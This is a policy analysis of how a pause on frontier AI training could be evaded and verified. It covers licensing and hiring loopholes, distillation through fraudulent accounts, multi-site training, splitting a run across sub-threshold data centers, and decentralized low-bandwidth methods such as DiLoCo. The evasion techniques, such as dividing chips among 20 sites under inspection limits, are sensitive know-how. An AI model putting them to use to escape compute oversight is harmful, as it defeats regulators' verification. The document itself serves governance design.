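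Anthropic could use the reserved chips to serve customers, and a pause would not automatically free them for its partners to train on. But from early 2027, either side can cancel Anthropic's arrangement with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, on 90 days' notice. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month under that arrangement once all the capacity is available. SpaceXAI is a direct competitor that develops its own frontier models. If Anthropic paused and gave up the chips to save money, SpaceXAI could train on them without receiving any files from Anthropic.

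### Hiring the team and licensing the technology

Microsoft had already shown how a large company can take over much of a lab's work without buying the lab. In March 2024 it hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two founders of Inflection AI, along with most of Inflection's staff. It reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly for a license to its models. Inflection remained a separate company but changed its business, and Suleyman went on to lead Microsoft's development of in-house models.

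Microsoft hired staff from Inflection and licensed its technology without buying the company. A ban on transferring weights would cover only the license, and an ownership test would cover neither the license nor the hiring. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority nevertheless decided in September 2024 that the hiring and associated arrangements amounted to a merger it could review, then cleared the deal because it saw no serious threat to competition. A pause could similarly treat a company as the paused developer's successor if it hires most of the training team and licenses the technology. This rule would be much harder to apply if thirty engineers left one at a time for five different employers.

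### Copying a model through its answers

A company can also distill a paused developer's model without a contract, by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers. It can do this without the developer's cooperation or knowledge. Pistillo and Villalobos cite experiments in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less training compute.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using Claude's outputs to train their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic identified the companies itself and favors tighter restrictions on Chinese access to chips, so it had an interest in publicizing the case. The number of exchanges also does not measure how much the three companies' models improved.

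Some arithmetic gives an idea of what 16 million exchanges could do. Assume that each contained 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, for a total of 3.2 × 10¹⁰. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. For a model that uses 100 billion weights at a time, one pass through the collected text would take

6 × 10¹¹ × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.9 × 10²² FLOP,

or about one five-thousandth of a 10²⁶ ceiling. No rule based on compute would detect training on that scale. But developers typically pretrain frontier models on more than 10 trillion tokens, several hundred times as many, so the copier would still need a capable model to start from. Stolen answers are a way to improve such a model cheaply, especially in skills like coding, and not a substitute for building it.

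If the best model stayed on sale during a pause, competitors could keep narrowing the gap by distilling it. Plain distillation mostly passes on what the teacher can already do, so it might not advance the frontier. In kickstarting, however, the student begins by imitating a teacher but goes on learning from its own attempts, and it can end up better than the teacher. Even if no student surpassed its teacher, the paused developer's lead would shrink month by month, which would give it a reason to end the pause early.

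The developer could withdraw its best model, but it would lose revenue while still paying for chips. It could instead limit how much each customer uses, hide the model's intermediate reasoning, or look for accounts that ask suspiciously similar questions. Customers can weaken these checks by using false identities, as they can when renting chips. Resale also makes the checks harder, because the developer may need a cloud company's help to identify customers who buy through its marketplace. Cloud marketplaces supplied 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

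The paused developer could also hide its own breach by keeping a large model unreleased and selling only a small model distilled from it. Pistillo and Villalobos would regulate any model whose teacher exceeded the threshold, even if the teacher was never released. This rule would work only if inspectors could find the teacher.

### Does it help to bind one company?

Anthropic appears doubtful about slowing down alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a promise to pace development only if the whole industry does. He also notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. The case against binding only one company is stronger when its partners already have its models. If OpenAI alone stopped, Microsoft would have the chips, a team, and at least some rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032.

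Developers can make licenses conditional, so that a partner could keep serving customers during a pause but lose the right to train from the weights until it ends. The October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI came close to this by attaching compute thresholds to models that Microsoft built with OpenAI's IP. A pause could use the same kind of threshold, set much lower. The companies also changed their agreement twice in about six months, so even long contracts can be revised when both sides want new terms.

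OpenAI could not make such a change alone, however, because Microsoft would have to agree to give up a right it holds through 2032 and would presumably want something in return. New licenses are easier because the developer can insist on the condition before it hands over the weights. A legislature could also override existing licenses, but if it were going to regulate Microsoft's training, applying the pause to Microsoft directly would be simpler.

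Suspending a license would give the developer grounds to sue, though it would not erase copies of the weights or what the partner's engineers have learned. Auditors could then check specifically whether any new model at the partner began from the licensed weights. The partner's training records should show this if they are complete, and a company like Microsoft has a lot to lose by falsifying them. License conditions would not cover models that Microsoft, Google and Amazon train entirely from their own work. Pausing one developer and suspending its licenses would still deny its partners new weights and research, which matters most if that developer is well ahead. If its partners are only a few months behind, they could soon surpass the paused model without using any of its technology.

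## Training runs that already span several data centers

A company that kept training during a rival's pause could split the work among several buildings. In multi-site training, several large data centers share one run and exchange results over fast dedicated fiber. Google, Microsoft and Meta have each built networks for this. They do this openly and for commercial reasons, so they have described much of the engineering. Inspectors who enforced a pause one building at a time would have trouble with such runs.

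### Why companies join sites

Developers spread training runs across several data centers mainly to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*, written with the electricity research institute EPRI, expects the largest single training runs in 2030 to draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts. Few places can supply that much. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, a 2025 study by Sevilla and Troynikov, cites the head of NextEra, the largest American utility, who said that some sites could readily support one gigawatt but that five would "take some work". Grid operators also take more than 55 months to process requests for connections above 200 megawatts. A developer may get power sooner by asking several utilities for a few hundred megawatts each.

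The need for land and power also led Microsoft to spread the work by building its second large AI site far from its first, according to the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. In that article, Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, says that training now takes "not just one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that". Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers*, reported in November that Google, Cisco and Marvell were all working on networks to join AI clusters in different regions.

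### How one run works in several places

Each site holds a complete copy of the model. At each training step, the software divides a batch of text among the sites, and each site uses its share to calculate a gradient, which indicates how much to adjust every weight. The sites then exchange and average their gradients and apply the same update to every copy, so that the copies are identical before the next step. This method is called data parallelism. Inside each site, the chips also divide up the model itself, which takes far more communication and is much harder to do over long distances.

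The fiber needs high bandwidth because the sites exchange gradients at every step, and these take up about as much space as the model. For a model with a trillion weights and 16 bits per gradient, each exchange is 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. An office connection of 10 gigabits per second would need 27 minutes to send that, and a long run has hundreds of thousands of steps. Microsoft's network for joining AI sites supports up to 400 terabits per second, according to a 2025 keynote quoted in *Multicluster training*, a web page that collects company statements. If all of that capacity were available between two sites, the exchange would take 0.04 seconds. Distance matters much less than bandwidth, since a signal in fiber covers 1,000 kilometers in about five milliseconds.

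In the ordinary version of this method, every site waits for the slowest one, so a fault at one site can hold up chips in another state. Reinforcement learning is less affected by such delays because sites can generate and grade attempts separately and need new weights only from time to time.

### What companies have confirmed, and what analysts infer

Google has confirmed the most about particular models. *Gemini* (2023), its technical report on the first Gemini models, describes how Google trained the largest, Gemini Ultra, in multiple data centers. Google grouped its TPU AI chips into "superpods" of 4,096, divided the model among the chips within each superpod, and used data parallelism between superpods. The report doesn't give the number of superpods, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites outside estimates of 12 to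 19, or roughly 49,000 to 78,000 chips.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same approach with newer chips, in several pods of 8,960 chips each across multiple data centers. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. Epoch AI estimates from the likely size of the run that Google used between 2 and 20 pods, and suspects that they were in two to four neighboring buildings, perhaps on one campus. The industry research firm SemiAnalysis forecast in *Multi-Datacenter Training* that Google would be capable of gigawatt-scale runs across several campuses in 2025, but this is not evidence that Google carried out such a run.

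OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) presented GPT-4.5 as the company's largest chat model yet. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said in a later podcast that the compute they needed "was not available as part of one cluster", so they "had to go to multicluster training". *GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated excerpts, quotes the podcast at length. Two clusters can share a campus, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) notes that the distances between the data centers are not public. A paper on power management that *Multicluster training* attributes to OpenAI refers to jobs that fill several data centers "in the same grid", which hints that the sites were fairly close together.

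Microsoft has announced the longest link. In November 2025 it said that its new Fairwater site in Atlanta, which had begun operating in October, was directly connected to its Fairwater site in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the network also connects older supercomputers, and Microsoft puts its dedicated fiber at 120,000 miles. A Microsoft manager described "a network of sites supporting that one job", but the announcements don't name any model trained across both sites. Microsoft's Russinovich said that nobody had yet needed to train across regions, because nobody else had reached Microsoft's scale. He was promoting a product, but if he was right, earlier multi-site runs, including Google's, used sites in the same region.

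Meta's *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), the newest account, reports that the company trained its Muse models on the first phase of Prometheus, a cluster in New Albany, Ohio. Prometheus now has hundreds of thousands of chips in multiple connected buildings, and Meta plans about a million. During the runs for one of the models, Muse Wonder, interruptions occurred on average once every 47,000 chip-hours, which would be about every 28 minutes for a job on 100,000 chips. Meta still kept useful work above 85 percent in pretraining and 90 percent in reinforcement learning, so good engineers can manage failures at this scale. Lee and colleagues do not specify how many buildings any one run used.

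Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a network layer meant to connect regions as well as buildings, with 16 to 48 petabits per second between each pair of regions. The lower figure, 16,000 terabits per second, is 40 times what Microsoft quoted for its network a year earlier. Meta does not say how far apart the regions are.

Companies have confirmed that they train frontier models across several data centers. The evidence that they train a single model across hundreds of miles is weaker, and consists mainly of networks built for that purpose and a May 2025 test, mentioned by Epoch AI, in which Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion weights across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

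### A ten-gigawatt run on paper

Epoch AI calculated how large a training run a company could spread across many data centers. It searched American records for gas power plants that stand idle much of the time and picked 23 in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. It then imagined a data center beside each plant, with 4,800 kilometers of fiber connecting the sites in a ring. Together the sites would draw 10 gigawatts and hold about 3.7 million chips. At 30 percent of peak speed, the chips would perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, 500 times the 10²⁶ ceiling that Alder accepted.

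The study assumes a model with 72 trillion weights and treats the whole run as pretraining, because that is the hardest case for distant sites. At each step the sites together process 1.1 billion tokens, which takes about 4.8 seconds. Every link in the ring carries 6 petabits per second in each direction, so sending the gradients takes

(72 × 10¹² × 16 bits) ÷ (6 × 10¹⁵ bits per second) = 0.19 seconds.

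The signal's trip around the ring adds another 0.024 seconds. Even if all the chips sat idle during the exchange, the run would take less than 5 percent longer than on a single site, or at most five extra days. The fiber and switches would cost about $410 million, under 1 percent of the roughly $90 billion needed to build the data centers, and the chips would cost more than the buildings.

This result depends heavily on batch size. Epoch AI extrapolated its figure from published research on much smaller runs. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used batches of at most 63 million tokens. If training works well only with batches a tenth as large as the study assumes, the sites would exchange gradients ten times as often, with less than half a second of computing in between. A run that stopped for each exchange would then take about 45 percent longer, though engineers could recover some of that time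 by starting to send gradients before the calculation finishes. The bandwidth now looks plausible, because six petabits per second, although 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, is well below what Meta describes between regions.

The study also lists practical objections. More links mean more things that can break, the software becomes more complicated, and a company would need fiber permits from many states. Sevilla and Troynikov doubt that these plants would be available, and expect companies to prefer one large campus wherever they can power it. They think developers would use a network of sites mainly for runs above 10 gigawatts.

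All of this evidence comes from very large sites that nobody is trying to hide. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, notes that frontier-scale data centers use too much power and land to escape grid monitoring and satellite images. Even the smallest site in the 23-site design would hold about 110,000 chips, and digging thousands of kilometers of trench along highways would also attract attention. We therefore learn little from this evidence about whether a developer could hide a run in small sites or carry one out over ordinary internet links. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* likewise concludes that governments should still be able to keep track of who trains frontier models. However, a verifier who knows about every building must still correctly add up what they contain.

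### How twenty compliant sites can break one rule

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, in effect until January 2025, required companies to report very large computing clusters. It defined a cluster as machines in a single data center that together could perform 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100s. A company that split that many chips between two connected data centers would not have had to report a cluster, though the order separately required reports on any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP.

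Suppose that a pause sends inspectors to every site with more than 10,000 H100s, on the theory that anything smaller is too slow to matter. Alder wants to do a run that needs 100,000. Scher and Thiergart use almost this example: the developer can divide the chips among 20 data centers with 5,000 each. Every site has half the number that would bring an inspector. Over 100 days, at 40 percent of peak speed, each performs

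5,000 × (0.4 × 10¹⁵) × (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) = 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is about a sixth of the ceiling. The total is 3.5 × 10²⁶, or three and a half times the ceiling. Alder has broken the rule on training without hiding a chip or falsifying a record at any site, and an inspector who did visit one of the buildings and checked only its own total would find that it complied.

A lower limit does not solve the problem. If inspections began at 2,000 chips, Alder would need at least 50 sites, but inspectors would have to visit far more unrelated buildings. A site with 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates of around 500 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and most data center power goes to work other than AI. They also suggest that a government determined to break an agreement would gladly pay 30 percent more for a divided run. That figure is illustrative,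 and the extra cost could be lower with good fiber.

### Adding up across sites

The verifier can instead add up the chips, but it matters whose chips it adds. The table applies four checks to the 20 sites.

| Arrangement | Limit of 10,000 per site | Total per owner | Total per customer | Logs of links between sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder owns and uses every site | Nothing to report | 100,000 chips | 100,000 chips | Regular exchanges among 20 sites |
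| Alder rents one site from each of 20 operators | Nothing to report | 5,000 for each operator | 100,000 chips | Regular exchanges among 20 sites |
| 20 front companies each rent one site for Alder | Nothing to report | 5,000 for each operator | 5,000 each, unless the verifier connects them to Alder | Regular exchanges among 20 sites |
| A large cloud company trains its own model there | Nothing to report | Part of a much larger fleet | 100,000, if its own teams count as customers | Regular exchanges among 20 sites |

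Totals per owner are the easiest to collect, and they work well for a developer with its own data centers. They are of little use for a large cloud company, which will exceed any sensible limit. Microsoft's linked sites serve OpenAI, Microsoft's own superintelligence team and its Copilot products, and the company designed the network to move work among the sites as needed. If Microsoft moved chips from OpenAI's work to its own, the owner's total would stay the same. Totals per customer would show the change if Microsoft reported its internal teams separately.

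When a customer uses several clouds, someone has to combine the providers' reports. Kryś and colleagues warn that a run split among cloud providers will be hard to detect unless the providers share information. Competitors won't willingly show one another their customer lists, so a regulator would probably have to collect the reports itself. It would also need identity checks to establish who is behind each customer.

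Logs of the links between sites can help identify a training run when the names on the contracts do not. In synchronous training, every site sends and receives about the same very large amount of data at each step, for months. Chat traffic from customers looks nothing like this. A verifier could see the pattern from a log of times and volumes without reading the data, so encryption, which Meta uses on the links between its regional networks, would not hide it. The logs are less informative about reinforcement learning, in which sites exchange data less often and generating attempts closely resembles serving customers. Methods that reduce communication further would also make the logs less informative.

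None of these totals is itself a violation, because a company may have 100,000 chips that only serve customers. The ceiling should apply to the whole run, as the thresholds in SB 53 and the EU's AI Act already do, and not to each building separately. It should also include the computation used to generate attempts for reinforcement learning, and treat models that are trained separately and later merged as one model. Otherwise Alder could train a partial model at each site and combine them at the end.

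The verifier then also needs to apply its margin of error to the whole run. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center records what its chips do and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. Alder's 20 sites have 10 million chip-days in 100 days, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 2.9 million. If inspectors let each site leave 30 percent of its time unexplained, each has only 150,000 spare chip-days, but together they have 3 million, which is enough for the run.

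The sum leaves out any site that isn't on the list. If 15 of Alder's 20 sites were in countries outside the agreement, the remaining five would add up to about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the ceiling. The main sign of the 15 outside sites would be heavy traffic on fiber that crossed the border.

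## Experiments in training over slow connections

To split a run among several dozen small sites without laying its own fiber, Alder would have to use connections that any business can rent. A one-gigabit-per-second line has 1/400,000 of the capacity that Microsoft quotes for its network between AI sites. Researchers have spent several years learning to train over such lines for reasons unrelated to evasion. Start-ups want to pool chips from many owners, and Google wants training runs that survive hardware failures. Their results are the best available evidence on whether a scattered run could work.

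### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In ordinary data-parallel training, the method behind the fiber-linked runs, sites exchange gradients about as large as the model at every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that using this method to train DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second would take about 5,000 years. Each of some 235,000 exchanges would take eight days.

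A smaller model and a better connection help, but not nearly enough. A model with 160 billion weights, at 16 bits each, takes up 320 gigabytes. At 100 megabits per second, sending it once takes

(320 × 10⁹ bytes × 8) ÷ (100 × 10⁶ bits per second) = 25,600 seconds,

or about seven hours. A run of 200,000 steps would spend more than 160 years sending data. If the sites exchanged results only once every 500 steps, they would do so 400 times and spend about 119 days on it. If they also compressed each message 150-fold, a single exchange would take under three minutes and all 400 would take 19 hours. Exchanging less often and sending less each time can both make the model worse, so the experiments have to measure how much quality the savings cost.

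### Training alone, then averaging

Local SGD is the oldest way to exchange results less often. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the basic training procedure, which adjusts the weights a little after each batch. In local SGD, each node (a self-contained group of chips at one location) does this alone for many steps, and then the nodes average their weights. In most earlier studies, nodes exchanged results at least every 20 steps, which is too often for slow links.

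In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a version that exchanges results far less often, called DiLoCo, for Distributed Low-Communication training. One round works as follows:

1. Every node starts from the same weights, θ.
2. Each node trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data, using a standard optimizer (a rule that turns gradients into weight changes). Node i finishes with weights θᵢ.
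3. Each node sends the difference between where it started and where it finished, θ − θᵢ.
4. A second, "outer" optimizer averages the differences and updates the shared weights, from which all the nodes begin the next round.

For k nodes, the update is

Δ = (1/k) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θₖ)]

new θ = OuterOpt(θ, Δ).

The simplest outer optimizer subtracts Δ from θ, which gives the plain average of the nodes' weights. Suppose that one weight starts at 1.00 and two nodes move it to 0.90 and 0.96. The average change is 0.07, so the new value is 0.93. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running total, v, of earlier changes:

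new v = μv + Δ

new θ = θ − α(Δ + μ × new v).

Here α sets the step size and μ, a number below one, sets how much earlier rounds count. If a weight has moved in the same direction for several rounds, momentum moves it further that way. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) found in *DiLoCo* that momentum worked much better than plain averaging.

The copies of the model diverge while the nodes train separately, so a larger H reduces communication but makes the average of the copies less useful. DiLoCo does not reduce communication within a node. Each node still needs fast links between its chips and enough memory for the whole model.

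### The first results, 2023 and 2024

The first experiments are now dated, but nearly all later work builds on them. Douillard and colleagues trained models with 60 to 400 million weights, which were tiny even then. In the main test, eight nodes trained a model of 150 million weights and exchanged results every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so lower is better. Ordinary training with the same compute and 500 times as much communication reached 15.30. Using that compute for eight times as many updates in sequence lowered perplexity to 14.72 but took eight times as long.

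Quality declined slowly as the exchanges became rarer. With H at 1,000, perplexity was only 2.9 percent higher than with H at 50. Going from eight nodes to 64 used eight times as much compute but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train a much larger model, INTELLECT-1, on up to 14 nodes of eight H100s each, spread across different continents. The model had 10 billion weights and trained on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. The nodes exchanged results every 100 steps and cut each number they sent to 8 bits. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that INTELLECT-1's nodes computed for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 8.3 minutes exchanging results, so they were computing about 82 percent of the time.

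INTELLECT-1 was a weak model for its size. It scored 32.7 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25. Meta's conventionally trained Llama 2 7B, which is smaller but was trained on twice as much text, scored 41.7. Epoch AI compares models by compute instead and finds a smaller shortfall. By its comparison, INTELLECT-1 performed about as well as a model with 1.5 billion weights that another developer had trained with similar compute at around the same time. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the slow links, because the models also differed in their data and training recipes.

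### Less waiting, and tolerance for failures

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, studied how DiLoCo performs as models grow. By Epoch AI's reading of their results, going from one node to eight reduces quality as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase has the same effect, matching a single cluster would take about twice its compute with 40 nodes and six times with 10,000. Epoch AI calls its extrapolation naive, but it gives a rough estimate of the extra compute a distributed run would need, which is substantial but which a company that badly wants the model could afford.

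DiLoCo reduces the total amount of data sent but not the peak, because the links stand idle for hours and then every node sends an update for the whole model at once. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) divided the model into fragments that the nodes send in turn while training continues. They also cut each number sent to 4 bits. Epoch AI estimates that the combined techniques reduce bandwidth about a hundredfold compared with ordinary data-parallel training. But faster nodes still had to wait for the slowest.

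Google removed that constraint in April 2026 with Decoupled DiLoCo, in which no node waits for another. A central program collects fragments from whichever nodes are ready, updates them and sends them back. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) compares the method with ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion weights, using eight nodes, and reports about the same quality at each size. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) gives average benchmark scores of 64.1 percent for the new method and 64.4 percent for ordinary training. In simulation, the bandwidth required among eight data centers fell from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84.

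Google also trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. According to Douillard, the run was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronization. The links are faster than an ordinary office connection, but Douillard says existing internet connections between data centers can provide that speed, so a company would not have to build anything.

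Google designed Decoupled DiLoCo to keep training when chips fail. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, it kept them doing useful work 88 percent of the time, against 58 percent for a conventional system that can drop failed groups and continue. Nodes can join partway through, and Google mixed two generations of chips in one run without losing quality. These properties matter for verification because closing one site of such a run would slow it down but not stop it, and a developer could use whatever chips were available.

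Researchers are still reducing the waiting in other ways. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, which appeared at a 2026 machine learning conference, replaces the exact average with an approximate one that nodes can partly compute while they train. Its tests used models with up to about a billion weights.

### Covenant-72B

The largest of these runs by compute is Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues described in March 2026. The model has 72.7 billion weights and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight for each token, this comes to

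6 × (72.7 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) = 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP,

or eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join. At least 70 participants did so at some point, but each round used updates from no more than 20 nodes, and 16.9 on average. The nodes trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results. By that account, they were computing for 94.5 percent of the time.

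Strong compression made this possible. For every block of 4,096 weights, a node sends only the 64 largest changes, each using 2 bits for the value and 12 for its position in the block. The node stores whatever it didn't send and adds it to the next round's changes, so small changes that keep recurring are eventually sent. A block therefore takes 896 bits, instead of 131,072 at 32 bits per weight. This is the 146-fold compression that Lidin and colleagues report, but compared with 16-bit numbers it is only 73-fold. The update for the 160-billion-weight model would therefore take nearly six minutes to send at 100 megabits per second, rather than under three.

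The reported link speeds seem too slow for a 70-second exchange. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. With the encoding just described, one node's update is about 2 gigabytes, which takes 2.4 minutes to upload. Each node must also download the updates of about 16 others, which takes more than eight minutes. Perhaps the links were faster than stated. If each exchange took 11 minutes, the nodes would still have been computing for about 65 percent of the time, which is wasteful but workable. But each node's downloads grow with the number of nodes, so a run with many more nodes would need faster connections or some way to average the updates before sending them on.

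The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, against 65.6 for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally on 2 trillion tokens. It did worse than Llama 2 on several other tests, including HellaSwag, a test of common sense, where it scored 80.6 against 84.3. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was not controlled. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and developers have since learned a lot about choosing training data, so better data could be hiding some of the harm done by the slow links. Still, the gap between INTELLECT-1 and an old conventional model had nearly disappeared in a little over a year.

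### Larger models in shorter runs

Some later models have more weights than Covenant-72B but received much less training. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes a run in which the company Macrocosmos trained a model with 100 billion weights on 48 older A100 chips in five American data centers. Macrocosmos calls the run the largest of its kind. To save money, it stopped after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens. The run used about 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 1/700 of the compute used for Covenant-72B. It was also not the first at this size. 0G, a blockchain company, says its DiLoCoX training framework, which it dates to June 2025, can handle 107 billion weights.

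In DiLoCo and its successors, every node must hold the whole model, which is why Covenant-72B required eight expensive chips per participant. For Orion-100B, Macrocosmos instead split the model into 16 consecutive stages and put each stage on a single chip. The chips then had to pass intermediate results to one another constantly, so the company compressed these 64-fold. The system trained at about 65 percent of the speed of equivalent chips in one data center, not counting pauses to synchronize. This shows that the communication works, but two days of training is far too little to judge the quality of the finished model.

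*Agora* (2026) describes a longer run, which finished in June 2026. Pluralis Research trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on 500 billion tokens in about six weeks with public participation, using 3.08 × 10²² FLOP. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) go further and train each part of a model separately toward its own target, so the parts hardly need to communicate during training. On a small text data set, their method came close to the quality of ordinary training. In their simulations, quality fell sharply once fewer than about 60 percent of the updates arrived on time.

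| Run | Weights | Training compute | Nodes | Links and exchanges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo (2023) | Up to 400 million | Under 10²¹ FLOP | 8 in the main test | Every 500 steps | Slightly better than ordinary training with the same compute and time |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 | Internet; every 100 steps | Weak for its size |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 12 billion | Not announced | Four regions | 2–5 gigabits per second; fragments sent continually | About equal to ordinary training in tests of up to 9 billion weights |
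| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72.7 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 16.9 on average | 500 megabits down and 110 up, as reported; every 30 steps | Comparable to a 2023 model of the same size |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 48 single chips | About 1,300 megabits down and 860 up; constant | Stopped too early to judge |

### The distance to the frontier

Alder's ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP is about 200 times the compute of Covenant-72B. In December 2025 Epoch AI put the largest internet-based runs at between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, around a thousandth of its estimate for the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B falls within that range, so it was no closer to Grok 4, and frontier developers have advanced since then. Conventional projects far from the frontier are also larger than Covenant-72B. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced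 an academic project on donated computing. Its model uses 23 billion of its weights at a time and trains on 18 trillion tokens. By the six-operations rule, that is about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or five times the compute of Covenant-72B.

Epoch AI found that the compute used in internet-based runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier training. If those rates continued, internet-based runs would catch up in about five and a half years, around the middle of 2031. But another 20-fold increase would have meant a run of roughly 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026, and Covenant-72B, Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B are all far below that.

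Epoch AI doubts that the trend can last long enough, because volunteers may not be able to gather the chips. It considered two precedents. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached a peak speed that would produce about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network uses about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money would buy an AI data center capable of a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concludes from these precedents that volunteer training networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold but are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

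Epoch AI estimates that with stronger compression, INTELLECT-1's approach could support a run with 64 times the compute, and that sending data during training could multiply that by four. Together, these changes would allow a training run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP without faster connections. Epoch AI expects some of the methods to fail at larger scale or in combination, but thinks there are enough of them that a frontier-scale run over the internet is probably feasible.

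Alder already has money and chips, so the main obstacle in Epoch AI's forecast doesn't apply to it. Alder could spread 30,000 H100s, enough to reach the ceiling in three months, across 40 nodes of 750 each. Covenant-72B used about half as many nodes, though they were far smaller. If the naive estimate is right that 40 nodes need twice the compute for the same quality, Alder would need six months or 60,000 chips to match the model a single cluster would have produced. This estimate excludes the cost of keeping the chips secret.

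Volunteer networks matter more for deciding where a pause should set its ceiling on training compute. Epoch AI notes that they limit how small a model regulators can control by monitoring large data centers. A ceiling of 10²³ FLOP would already be too low to enforce this way, since Covenant-72B's training exceeded it with about 20 small nodes at a time. A ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP leaves a wider margin, but networks the size of Folding@home would remove much of it.

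### Why reinforcement learning needs even less communication

Sites that generate attempts for reinforcement learning need a copy of the weights only occasionally, and they send back only text. An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 kilobytes, while a model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. In pretraining, by contrast, every node has to send changes to the whole model.

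The sites also don't need the latest weights. Developers often let them generate attempts with a version two to five updates old, so the chips can keep working while a new copy arrives. Only the chips that update the weights need a fast network. In 2025 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 from an existing model of 32 billion weights, using attempts generated by more than 800 nodes. Those nodes used four times as much compute as the nodes that updated the weights.

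INTELLECT-2 is stronger evidence that the arrangement works than that it produces good results. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which the model seemed to do worse than the one it started from, though it was unclear whether distributed training was the cause. Prime Intellect, which specializes in distributed training, then trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting. The company evidently saw reasons to use a conventional cluster when it could get one.

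Reinforcement learning is nevertheless the easiest work for a paused developer to distribute across sites. Alder could start from the weights of its latest model, without new pretraining.

### Volunteers and evaders

All these runs took place in the open, with no attempt to hide the chips and no inspector looking for them. Covenant-72B's participants coordinated through a public blockchain and left their updates in online storage whose location every other participant could see. The runs are therefore evidence that training over ordinary connections works, but they don't measure how likely a verifier would be to notice it.

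Training over slow connections would be easier in some ways for a single owner. Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organization coordinates many sites, from decentralized training, in which a community contributes chips and nobody is in charge. Most of the start-ups pursue decentralized training, and much of their effort goes into dealing with strangers. The Covenant-72B project had to test whether updates improved the model and reject participants who appeared to be copying others. Alder would trust its own sites, and could give them identical chips and pay for faster lines.

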